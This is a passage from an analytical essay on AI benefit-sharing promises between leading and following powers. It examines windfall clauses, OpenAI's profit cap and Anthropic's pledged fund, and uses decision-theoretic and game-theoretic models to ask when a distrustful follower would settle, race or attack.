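The total for that year is $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. The money would go to a *distributor*, an organisation that is party to the contract and could sue for payment.

The terms are unusually clear, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a firm might escape them. It might book its profits in a subsidiary, so the clause should count the profits of the whole group. Or it might sell its AI to a firm that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. They concede that other loopholes probably remain. They also tentatively recommend letting an appropriate tax replace the obligation, with an independent body judging which taxes qualify.

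It is harder to tell from a signature whether a firm would be willing to keep the promise. Signing the clause costs little because few firms expect such profits. In the example, a firm with a 1 percent chance of the windfall faces an expected cost of about $650 million, with future payments discounted at 10 percent a year. A firm that became confident of winning would be less inclined to sign, so an early signature is little evidence of how a firm would behave later. Yet the gains from a settlement are largest when the parties sign early.

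### How OpenAI's cap disappeared

OpenAI made a more concrete promise in 2019, when it created a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps. But in 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would take it past 600 times within ten years.

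OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the new structure had no cap on investors' returns, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received 26 percent of the shares, with a warrant for more if the company keeps growing. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued that stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. If the first investors bought in at a valuation of $3 billion or less, their shares would already have been worth more than 100 times what they paid, before allowing for dilution by later investors, and the cap was removed at about the time it would have started to limit their returns.

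Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps would have let investors and staff keep the first $1 trillion of profits:

| Total profits | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

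The warrant would improve the right-hand column by an unknown amount. In ordinary outcomes the nonprofit is better off, and it has valuable shares now, as Taylor stresses. It is worse off in the extreme outcome, which the cap was meant for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the warrant's formula is secret, and he doesn't expect OpenAI to honour the warrant.

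The case should worry a follower, even though "theft" is a strong word for a change that the nonprofit's own board accepted and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, allowed. The promisor didn't have to break its promise, because it could lawfully replace it before most of the money fell due. A follower that considers only the chance of a breach would miss this risk.

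### Newer pledges

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that stockholders still had to approve this, that the fund would be an entity within the company, and that its beneficiaries were still undecided. *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the fund could receive another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's valuation above a baseline, if the board agrees.

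That wording can be read two ways. If each 50 percent increase is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value contains five full steps and gives the fund another 10 percent of the shares. If each is measured from the original value, the same rise contains eighteen steps and gives the fund another 36 percent. The board can refuse, so the fund might get nothing extra on either reading.

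Elon Musk's pledge is much clearer about the amount. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that he promised one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, "to every kid in America" in 2027. But courts don't ordinarily enforce a bare promise of a gift.

Other plans are not yet promises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies each give American sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, describes President Trump's interest in similar stakes. Both ideas would benefit Americans. They might even worry a foreign follower, because a government that owns part of a company has one more reason to keep the company's profits at home.

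| Commitment | Who owes what | When | Who could enforce it | What excuses non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposal) | Signatory: 1 to 50% of profits above set thresholds | Every year with profits above 0.1% of world output | The distributor, in court | Lower profits; perhaps an appropriate tax |
| OpenAI's cap (until 2025) | OpenAI: everything above the caps, to its nonprofit | Once investors reached their caps | The nonprofit's board; state attorneys general | A lawful restructuring |
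| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | OpenAI: additional shares | At a valuation milestone | The Foundation | Missing the milestone |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic: 5% of shares, perhaps more | After stockholders approve | Unsettled | A refusal by stockholders or, for the extra shares, the board |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | Musk: one share per American child | 2027 | Nobody, unless he signs something binding | Lack of a binding contract |

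### When a government overrules a company

A government can also stop a company from keeping a promise it is willing to keep. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. An executive order that June on early government access to new models had disclaimed any licensing requirement, so stated policy was a poor guide to what the government would do.

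A follower whose share is access to AI therefore depends on the government's willingness as well as the company's. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of cutting off access, the follower's chance of losing it would be 19 percent. The follower might also have no claim to compensation, since supply contracts commonly excuse a seller when a government order prevents delivery. The interruption moves the range up for promises of access, though it lasted less than three weeks and is no evidence that the United States would expropriate anyone.

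### Promises about income that doesn't exist yet

Most of the wealth in an AI settlement doesn't exist yet, which causes legal trouble even for private parties who can go to court. Forethought imagines the United States one day giving every citizen a tradeable certificate for a share of the stars. Someone who wanted to bet on this beforehand would have to pledge a certificate that didn't exist yet, so an escrow agent couldn't hold it.

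In most common-law jurisdictions, a person generally can't transfer a right to income from a contract that hasn't been made, because that right doesn't exist yet. English courts have softened this rule since *Holroyd v Marshall* (1862), and an agreement to hand over future property can take effect when the property arrives, provided that the other side has paid for it and the court can tell which property the parties meant. Even when future income is certain, the law restricts people from signing it away, partly to protect their livelihoods. Forethought concludes that today's courts would not recognise bets on windfalls that may never happen.

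A company that promises part of its future profits is in a stronger legal position, because it is agreeing to pay a debt later rather than trying to transfer an asset now. The main obstacle is that courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that distributors could take on duties, such as setting up programmes to spend the money. Without such duties, American courts can still enforce a promise that others predictably relied on if injustice would otherwise result, and they have traditionally favoured promises to charities.

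Contract law could probably handle a windfall clause if the courts still worked. But a firm that owed money under such a clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or outmatch its opponents in court. They suggest giving distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. Even this remedy would be unavailable to a follower state dealing with a leading state, because no court has authority over both.

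### What could narrow the range

Doubts about a promise's terms are the easiest to reduce, because this takes better drafting and no forecasting. A settlement can name amounts, dates, and someone other than the leader to decide disputes. For example, Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives it access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models. The agreement also provides for an independent panel to verify those models (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

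Engineering evidence can help us judge the leader's ability. If submarines stay hard to find and missile defences keep failing against decoys, the top of the range for u should fall. Inspections that could detect secret data centres would lower it further.

Evidence about willingness helps only if a leader that means to keep its word is more likely to produce it. Suppose an aggressive leader is half as likely as a restrained one to take some costly step. If the leader takes it, applying Bayes' rule to both ends of the range lowers w from 20–50 percent to 11–33 percent, and q from 5–40 percent to about 3–27 percent. If both kinds of leader are equally likely to take the step, nothing changes. Patell and Guest argue that money spent up front doesn't help tell them apart, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack and so would gladly pay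 too. They see more value in continuing diplomacy, which can at least show whether the leader's aims are shifting.

A record of similar cases would help most. In the statistician Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996), an observer who has seen k breaches in N comparable cases puts the chance of another between k/(N + s) and (k + s)/(N + s), where s sets how cautious the observer is. With s = 2, two breaches in ten cases give a range of 17 to 33 percent, and ten in fifty give 19 to 23 percent. With no cases, the range is 0 to 100 percent.

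No state has ever held a decisive advantage, so a follower has no past cases from which to estimate the chance that the leader will gain one and abuse it. A range of zero to 100 percent would be justified only if past cases were its sole evidence. To put the top of the range at 100 percent, the follower must take seriously the idea that a decisive advantage is certainly possible, that the leader will certainly gain one and that it will certainly abuse it. If the follower allows at most 90 percent for each step, given the ones before, the ceiling falls to about 73 percent. A floor of zero is just as hard to defend, because power has often changed people.

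A range of 0 to 1 is fair for the probability that a promise will be kept if the promise is so vague that nobody could say what would break it, but clearer wording would fix that. Anyone who claims complete ignorance about whether a well-drafted promise will be kept should also explain why they aren't just as ignorant about the follower's chances in a race or a war, which depend on much of the same untested technology.

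## When a doubtful guarantee reverses the worst-case ranking

Forethought points out that if a deal is attractive enough, both parties can accept some chance that it falls apart. The follower can work out how large a chance it can accept by comparing what it would get if the promise were kept, what it would get if the promise were broken, and what it could get by acting now.

### How much doubt a follower can accept

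The calculation uses the following quantities:

- v_s is the follower's utility if the leader keeps its promise.
- v_b is the follower's utility after a breach, when it has only its floor.
- a is the expected utility of the best alternative to settling, such as a race, sabotage or an attack. For now, suppose the follower knows this figure exactly.
- q is the probability of a breach. The follower takes every value from q_lo to q_hi seriously.

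For any single value of q, the settlement's expected utility is

(1 − q)v_s + q·v_b = v_s − q(v_s − v_b)

The difference v_s − v_b is what a breach costs the follower. Since a breach makes the follower worse off, every increase in q lowers the value of the settlement. The least favourable probability is therefore always q_hi, and the settlement's value under the maxmin rule is

v_s − q_hi(v_s − v_b)

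The follower turns the settlement down when this is less than a, which happens when

q_hi > (v_s − a) / (v_s − v_b)

The top of the fraction is what the follower would give up by rejecting a promise the leader would have kept. The bottom is what the follower would lose if the leader broke the promise. If a kept promise is worth 10, a broken one 0 and the alternative 7, the follower can accept up to a 30 percent chance of a breach.

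Doubt can change the ranking only if racing is worse for the follower than a kept promise but better than a broken one. The follower should never settle if it would get more from racing than from a kept promise, and should always settle if even a broken promise would leave it better off than racing. The threshold is a ratio of two utility differences, so it doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem leaves arbitrary.

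The threshold itself is older than that theorem. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived it for a Soviet decision to launch an all-out nuclear attack on the United States. In his notation, v₁₁ is the Soviet utility of peace, v₂₁ that of striking first and v₁₂ that of suffering an American first strike. The Soviets would prefer to strike once they thought the chance of an American attack was higher than

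(v₁₁ − v₂₁) / (v₁₁ − v₁₂)

He called this probability the "critical risk". The formula is the same, with peace in place of a kept promise and an American surprise attack in place of a breach.

Ellsberg used it to show how a military improvement can backfire. He imagined a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. A well-planned Soviet first strike could destroy them on the ground, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Soviets value peace at 100, striking first at 40 and suffering a first strike at 20. Their critical risk is 60/80, or 75 percent. If the new missiles lower the value of suffering a first strike to 0, the critical risk falls to 60/100, or 60 percent, and weaker signs of an American attack would be enough to make the Soviets strike. A leader in AI likewise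 lowers its follower's critical risk if it builds weapons that would make a breach more devastating, even if it never intends to use them.

In this calculation, the Soviets have a single estimate of the chance of attack. Replacing it with q_hi reverses the ranking, so a settlement that looks better on a middling estimate looks worse under the maxmin rule.

### A race at even odds

Forethought's two powers can have 5,000 units each by agreement or race for an even chance of 10,000 units or 1. Suppose the follower knows that the odds are even, and that a breach would leave it with 1 unit, the same as the loser of a race. In natural logarithms, v_s is 8.52, v_b is 0 and a is 4.61, so the threshold is

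(8.52 − 4.61) / (8.52 − 0) = 0.46

Now suppose the follower can't narrow the probability of a breach to less than the range from 10 to 60 percent:

| Breach probability | Expected utility of settling | Sure amount of equal value | Expected utility of racing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (bottom of the range) | 7.67 | 2,130 units | 4.61 | Settle |
| 35% (midpoint) | 5.54 | 254 units | 4.61 | Settle |
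| 60% (top of the range) | 3.41 | 30 units | 4.61 | Race |

A follower that goes by the midpoint of the probability range settles, while one that uses the maxmin rule races, even if they agree on every payoff and on the range itself.

A 46 percent threshold still allows a lot of doubt. If the range ran from 5 to 40 percent, the settlement would be worth 5.11 at worst, equal to a sure 166 units, and even a follower that used the maxmin rule would settle. A weaker follower can accept far more doubt. If it knew it had only a one-in-ten chance of winning the race, its threshold would be 89 percent.

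The threshold is close to 50 percent because the follower would lose the race half the time, and losing would leave it as badly off as a breach. A settlement that fails less than half the time therefore makes ruin less likely. The threshold is slightly below 50 percent because winning the race would give the follower more than the promised share. The leader can do little to overcome the follower's doubts by promising more, since even a promise of all 10,000 units would raise the threshold only to 50 percent.

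The threshold also depends on how strongly the follower dislikes risk. Forethought uses a square-root utility function in another example, and the table below adds it and two others to the logarithm:

| Utility of r units | Highest breach probability at which the follower settles |
|---|---|
| r (no dislike of risk) | None, since it slightly prefers the race even to a certain share |
| √r | 29% |
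| ln r | 46% |
| −1/r (very strong dislike of risk) | Just under 50% |

The follower can therefore be cautious in two ways, which have opposite effects on whether it races. The more it dislikes gambling with its resources, the more doubt about the leader it can accept before it races. But if it also dislikes unknown probabilities, it will judge the settlement by the top of the range, which makes racing more attractive. So we can't predict whether the follower will race just from knowing that it is cautious.

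### An attack at a known cost

Patell and Guest's game suits a follower that is thinking of attacking. The follower gets 0 if the leader gains a decisive advantage but doesn't exploit it. It gets −c if it starts a preventive conflict, and −V if it waits and the leader exploits its advantage, where V is larger than c. With these payoffs, the threshold becomes c/V. A follower that uses the maxmin rule attacks when

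q_hi·V > c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 30, so the threshold is 30 percent, and the breach probability is between 5 and 40 percent. At the midpoint of 22.5 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 22.5, which is less than the loss of 30 from a conflict, so the follower waits. The maxmin rule uses the top of the range, where waiting has an expected loss of 40, so it favours an attack.

In terms of losses, the follower chooses the option with the smaller maximum expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their rule to this older criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald thought reasonable when the prior probabilities are unknown or don't exist.

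Patell and Guest's game contains no ambiguity of its own. Both states start with the same single probability that the leader is restrained, and in one variant a restrained leader may later turn aggressive. Replacing these probabilities with ranges shows how two doubts that are tolerable separately can together lead the follower to attack. Suppose the follower is at least 80 percent confident that the leader is restrained now, and puts the chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive at no more than 25 percent. Suppose also that any leader that is aggressive once it has its advantage will exploit that advantage. The follower would wait if it had only the first doubt, which makes q_hi 20 percent, or only the second, which makes it 25 percent. With both doubts, q_hi is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40 percent, and the follower attacks.

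This assumes that the two worst figures could both be right, which may not be true. The follower may doubt the present government mainly because it is packed with hardliners. Any moderates who do hold power may then have shown that they can resist pressure to change. If so, the follower would have to rule out some combinations of figures, and q_hi would be lower than 40 percent.

The game also leaves out any promised share, since it sets the value of peace at zero. If the leader offers a share worth s to the follower, and the follower loses it in a breach, the threshold rises from c/V to

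(s + c) / (s + V)

With s = 20, this is 50/120, or 42 percent, which is just above the top of the range. The settlement is now worth 20 − 0.4 × 120 = −28 at worst, compared with −30 for an attack, so the follower waits. A share worth about 17 would have been enough. If q_hi were 60 percent instead, the leader would have to offer a share worth 75. Sharing benefits can therefore prevent an attack even when the follower judges each option by its worst case, but the share required rises steeply with the follower's doubts.

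The leader can't observe how much the follower fears a conflict or how high a breach probability it takes seriously, so it has to estimate both. Ellsberg warned that American estimates of Soviet calculations could be badly mistaken, that the calculations could change, and that the Soviets might attack without calculating at all. He therefore wanted a wide gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking. If the follower's q_hi is 25 percent and the leader estimates that the follower expects a conflict to cost 30, waiting appears better for the follower by only 5 units. If the leader accepts this margin but the follower actually expects a conflict to cost 24, the follower will attack.

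### Only the top of the range counts

Under the maxmin rule, q_lo doesn't appear in the value of a settlement at all. The table below returns to the race at even odds, which is worth 4.61, and changes the range of breach probabilities:

| Range | Settlement at the midpoint | Settlement under maxmin | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–60% | 5.54 | 3.41 | Race |
| 0–60% | 5.96 | 3.41 | Race |
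| 50–60% | 3.83 | 3.41 | Race |
| 10–45% | 6.17 | 4.68 | Settle |
| 40–45% | 4.90 | 4.68 | Settle |

The follower's decision stays the same whether good news lowers the bottom of the range from 10 percent to zero or bad news raises it to 50 percent. Lowering the top of the range to 45 percent is enough to make the follower settle.

In the last row, the follower becomes sure that the probability of a breach lies between 40 and 45 percent, which is above the midpoint of its original range. It switches from racing to settling even though the leader now looks less trustworthy than that midpoint suggested. A leader could therefore make a settlement more acceptable by becoming more predictable, even if it also became somewhat less trustworthy on average.

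A leader that wants to reassure its follower should focus on the highest estimate of a breach that the follower still takes seriously. Suppose nine of the follower's advisers put the chance of a breach at 10 percent and one puts it at 60. If the follower takes all ten seriously, it will value the settlement as if all of them had said 60. Convincing the nine that the chance is really 5 percent would not change that valuation. Convincing the tenth that it is 45 percent would prevent the race, and so would persuading the follower that the tenth adviser isn't credible. For the same reason, anyone who wants a conflict needs only one alarming estimate that the follower can't dismiss.

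A costly signal can work by lowering q_hi, the top of the range for q. In the basic version of Patell and Guest's game, the leader is certain to gain its advantage and its aims don't change, so q is the chance that it is aggressive. If an aggressive leader is half as likely as a restrained one to take some step, seeing the leader take it lowers q_hi from 40 to 25 percent. With no promised share, the worst expected loss from waiting then falls from 40 to 25. That is less than the cost of a conflict, so the follower waits.

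Less extreme rules do take account of the bottom of the range. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) discusses one called α-maxmin, which mixes the worst case and the best case. If α is the weight on the worst case, then for a settlement the rule amounts to using the single probability

α·q_hi + (1 − α)·q_lo

The maxmin rule sets α, the weight on the unfavourable end of the range, at 100 percent, and using the midpoint sets it at 50 percent. In the race example, the follower races only if α is above 72 percent, and in the attack example it attacks only if α is above 71 percent. The reversals therefore require the follower to give the unfavourable end at least two and a half times as much weight as the favourable end, but not to ignore the favourable end. At α = 75 percent, the follower in the race example would race, but it would settle if good news lowered the bottom of its range from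 10 percent to zero.

Ellsberg thought that people facing ambiguity act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate. If the follower's best estimate is the midpoint of its range, it would have to raise that estimate from 35 to 46 percent to race in the first example, and from 22.5 to 30 percent to attack in the second, an increase of about a third in each case. It is hard to say whether a third counts as "somewhat", but it is much less than the increase required by the maxmin rule.

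### Complete ignorance

If the follower's range runs from zero to 100 percent, the settlement's value under the maxmin rule is v_s − (v_s − v_b) = v_b, which is its floor. The size of the promised share then makes no difference, so a promise of 9,999 units is worth no more than a promise of 2.

This leads to extreme choices. In Forethought's example, the floor is 1 unit, while a race with a known 1 percent chance of winning is worth about 1.1 units. A completely ignorant follower would therefore turn down half the world's resources for a race it would lose 99 times out of 100. In the second example, it would attack even if conflict meant a loss of 99 and exploitation a loss of 100.

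Knowing even a little about the chance of a breach makes the choices much less extreme. If that chance is at most about 73 percent, the ceiling given earlier, Forethought's settlement would be worth about 10 units at worst, and the follower would race only if its chance of winning were above about 25 percent.

### Doubt on one side only

In both examples, only the settlement is ambiguous. The follower doesn't know how likely the leader is to break its promise, but it knows exactly how likely it is to win a race and how much it would lose in a conflict. In reality it knows neither, so a follower that applies the maxmin rule consistently must replace *a* with the alternative's worst-case value.

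Uncertain odds in a race or uncertain costs of war could therefore cancel the reversal. In the first example, the follower returns to settling if the worst-case value of the race is below 3.41. In the second, it returns to waiting if the worst-case expected cost of a conflict is above 40. The ranges for the settlement and the alternative might also be linked, since the same technical breakthrough could help the leader win a race, survive a war and get away with a breach.

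The reversal combines separately published parts. Gilboa and Schmeidler formalised the rule, Ellsberg supplied the threshold, and the payoffs come from Forethought and from Patell and Guest. The closest published argument is in Ben-Haim's *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), which considers a state that can start a war or refrain. The state's best information is that the other side won't attack, so refraining looks better. But that information may be wrong, and the more error the state allows for, the worse both options could turn out. Ben-Haim assumes that the worst outcome of refraining gets worse faster, because the other side might attack first and do far more damage than expected. Beyond some level of error, a state that wants the least bad worst outcome starts the war, even though both sides seem to prefer peace.

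Ben-Haim applies this reasoning to Israel's decision to attack its neighbours in June 1967, though he doesn't claim that Israeli leaders thought this way. With his method, info-gap theory, he uses no probabilities and instead examines how far reality could depart from the best estimate. But his argument depends on the same lopsided assumption as the two examples here, because he takes the outcome of starting a war to be less uncertain than that of refraining. He notes that the method also works when starting a war looks better at first, in which case greater uncertainty about the war could make refraining the more robust choice.

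Ben-Haim thinks a state should decide what result it can't do without, then choose the option that can tolerate the most error in its information and still deliver that result. This differs from minimising the worst outcome, and it can reverse the ranking again. Suppose the follower in Forethought's example needs the equivalent of at least a sure 50 units. A race at known even odds is worth 100, so it always meets the requirement, while the settlement fails to if the probability of a breach is above 54 percent. The race is therefore more robust. If the follower needs the equivalent of 150 units, the race can never provide that, while the settlement can if the probability of a breach is at most 41 percent. On Ben-Haim's criterion the follower should then settle, even if it believes the probability could be as high as 60 percent.

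## Racing as the preventive action

A follower that turns down a settlement and races instead is still exposed to the leader it distrusts. If it loses the race, it will face that leader without any promise of a share in AI's benefits.

### What the loser of a race has in common with a betrayed partner

Suppose that the rival gains a decisive advantage. In Forethought's units, the follower's position then depends on how the rival behaves and on whether the follower settled:

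| The dominant rival is | Follower that settled | Follower that raced and lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 5,000 | 10 at most |
| Aggressive | 1 | 1 |

Racing can help the follower only if it stops the rival from becoming dominant or leaves the follower with leverage that even a dominant rival would have to respect, such as advanced AI of its own. Otherwise, the follower does at least as well by settling, whichever kind of rival it faces.

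A follower that races first, planning to settle if the race goes badly, may find it is too late to make a deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such deals to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

### When the odds of winning are unknown too

Racing looked safer than settling when q_hi was 60 percent and the follower knew that it had an even chance of winning. In reality, the follower may not know its odds, because the rival may have secret data centres or find a better way to train its models. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that spies could steal a leading state's models and reduce its lead.

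Suppose the follower can say only that its chance of winning is between 30 and 70 percent. Winning is worth 9.21 and losing is worth 0, so the worst-case values are:

- Race: 0.3 × 9.21 = 2.76
- Settlement: 0.4 × 8.52 = 3.41

The follower now settles, although it trusts the leader no more than before and the midpoint of its range is still 50 percent. With q_hi at 60 percent, racing has a better worst case than settling only if the follower is sure its chance of winning is above 37 percent.

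The rival is in the same position. The race's worst-case value of 2.76 is equivalent to a sure 16 units, compared with 100 when the odds were known to be even. Ambiguity about who would win therefore makes both sides more willing to sign, even though ambiguity about the promise makes them more wary.

The result depends on the assumption that the loser is left with 1 unit in every case. If there is at least a 40 percent chance that the winner would let the loser keep its original 10 units, the worst-case value of racing rises to 3.41, and the two options tie.

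Ambiguity about its chance of winning gives a follower that is well behind even less reason to race. If it knows only that this chance is between 5 and 20 percent, it should settle unless q_hi is above about 95 percent, compared with 89 percent when it knows the chance is 10 percent.

### What a follower gives up by settling

The best argument for racing is that a settlement may require the follower to close the programme that would protect it after a breach. The loser of a close race still has some of the best AI in the world. If that is enough to protect its original 10 units, which have a utility of 2.30, then a race with a 30 percent chance of winning is worth 2.76 + 0.7 × 2.30 = 4.37. This is well above 3.41, so the follower should race after all.

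The strength of this reply depends on the terms of the settlement. If the follower may keep enough of its programme to protect the same 10 units after a breach, the settlement is worth 3.41 + 0.6 × 2.30 = 4.79 in the worst case and is again the better option.

A follower that kept its researchers and computers might also be able to resume the race after a breach and win. Let k be its chance of doing so, and suppose that it otherwise ends up with 1 unit, as the loser of a race does. With q_hi at 60 percent, the settlement's worst-case value is

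3.41 + 0.6 × k × 9.21

A race at known even odds is worth 4.61, so the follower prefers to settle if k is more than about 22 percent. The table gives the figure for other odds:

| Lowest credible chance of winning a race now | Worst-case value of racing | Chance of still winning after a breach at which settling is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3.41 | 0% |
| 40% | 3.68 | 5% |
| 45% | 4.14 | 13% |
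| 50% | 4.61 | 22% |
| 60% | 5.53 | 38% |

A follower with even odds could thus give up more than half of its chance of winning and still be better off settling. However, the loss may be larger than that, because in an intelligence explosion a few months of restraint could leave the follower too far behind to recover. A follower applying the maxmin rule must use the lowest value of k that it takes seriously. The leader may also suspect that a programme strong enough to win after a breach is meant to help the follower cheat.

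A follower can keep some leverage without racing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and learn to counter hostile military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is for its leaders to still have good options however the technology develops. A follower could do much the same under a settlement, and such defences might alarm the leader less than a rival superintelligence project would.

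### The case for racing

Most well-known advocates of racing have in mind the United States, the likelier leader. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. Katzke and Futerman quote both men and explain the resulting argument that if coming second means being at an adversary's mercy, a state has to come first to protect itself.

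Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A state that was well ahead could use part of its lead for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a serious argument, but it can't work for both sides at once, because a follower that races hard and nearly catches up takes away the time the leader would have had for safety work.

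In "Racing Toward Clarity", part of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Clarity about what AI can do would matter to a party that worries about ambiguity, because it might lower q_hi. But if that clarity arrives only when one side has pulled ahead, it comes too late for the even split that both would have accepted earlier.

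The most worked-out formal case is by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states each decide when to deploy an AGI system worth V. Deployment costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The state that deploys second receives a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

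- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both states suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels out of the comparison. Each state therefore wants to be first whenever V > I / ((1 − 2S)π). But deployment has a positive expected value only if V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

For example, let I be 10, π be 80 percent, D be 500 and S be zero. A state will rush to deploy first once V passes 12.5, although deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 137.5. Between those figures is what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which both states race towards an outcome that each expects to be bad. If D doubles to 1,000, the upper figure rises to 262.5 but the lower one doesn't change, so a worse disaster widens the region without making a race less likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result for companies.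 In its model, they race despite a negative expected value once the market is large enough.

Tan can leave the disaster out of the comparison between racing and waiting only by assuming that a state can't reduce the danger by holding back. If it waits, its rival deploys an equally unsafe system. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival will accelerate by default. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list a similar belief, that somebody else is racing or soon will be, among the four main assumptions behind the case for racing.

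That belief may be wrong about China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They add that talk of a race could push China into one. Some opinions in the United States have shifted. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that in September 2026 Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

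Tan's own remedies include sharing the prize. If the state that deploys second is certain to receive half of the value, neither state gains anything by deploying first. A doubtful promise of half still reduces the incentive to race, but by less. With a 60 percent chance of a breach, the expected share is 20 percent, and the value of V at which the race begins rises from 12.5 to 20.8.

### Whether a rival would answer restraint with restraint

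In other models, each side's restraint reduces the danger, and the results are less gloomy. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two equally capable countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first.

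A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c to the shared risk. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the loss is larger, there are two stable outcomes, one where both accelerate and one where neither does. With Forethought's utilities, the difference between winning and losing, A − B, is 9.21. If x is 30 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 9.21 = 1.84, so mutual restraint is stable as long as c is greater than 1.84.

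Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely in any one round and if ordinary AI progress brings greater benefits at the normal pace. But in every version, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root finds that repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

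A follower should be particularly interested in what happens when the two sides are unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a choice between racing to superintelligence and observing a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts, and this costs both states C. A further parameter, σ, measures how uncertain the technology is. When the two states are equally capable, the model's formulas give these thresholds for C:

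| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Either is stable if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loser gets nothing) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 1 (loser gets nothing) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

A promise to share AI's benefits is meant to leave the loser of the race better off, and anything that does so makes a moratorium easier to sustain. Uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neither side can count on winning by sprinting.

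Now suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader prefers to pause if the follower does, even if losing control does no harm beyond the lost prize. The follower still races unless C is above about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this pattern "subversion". The follower's motive here is less flattering than fear of a breach, and a leader would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

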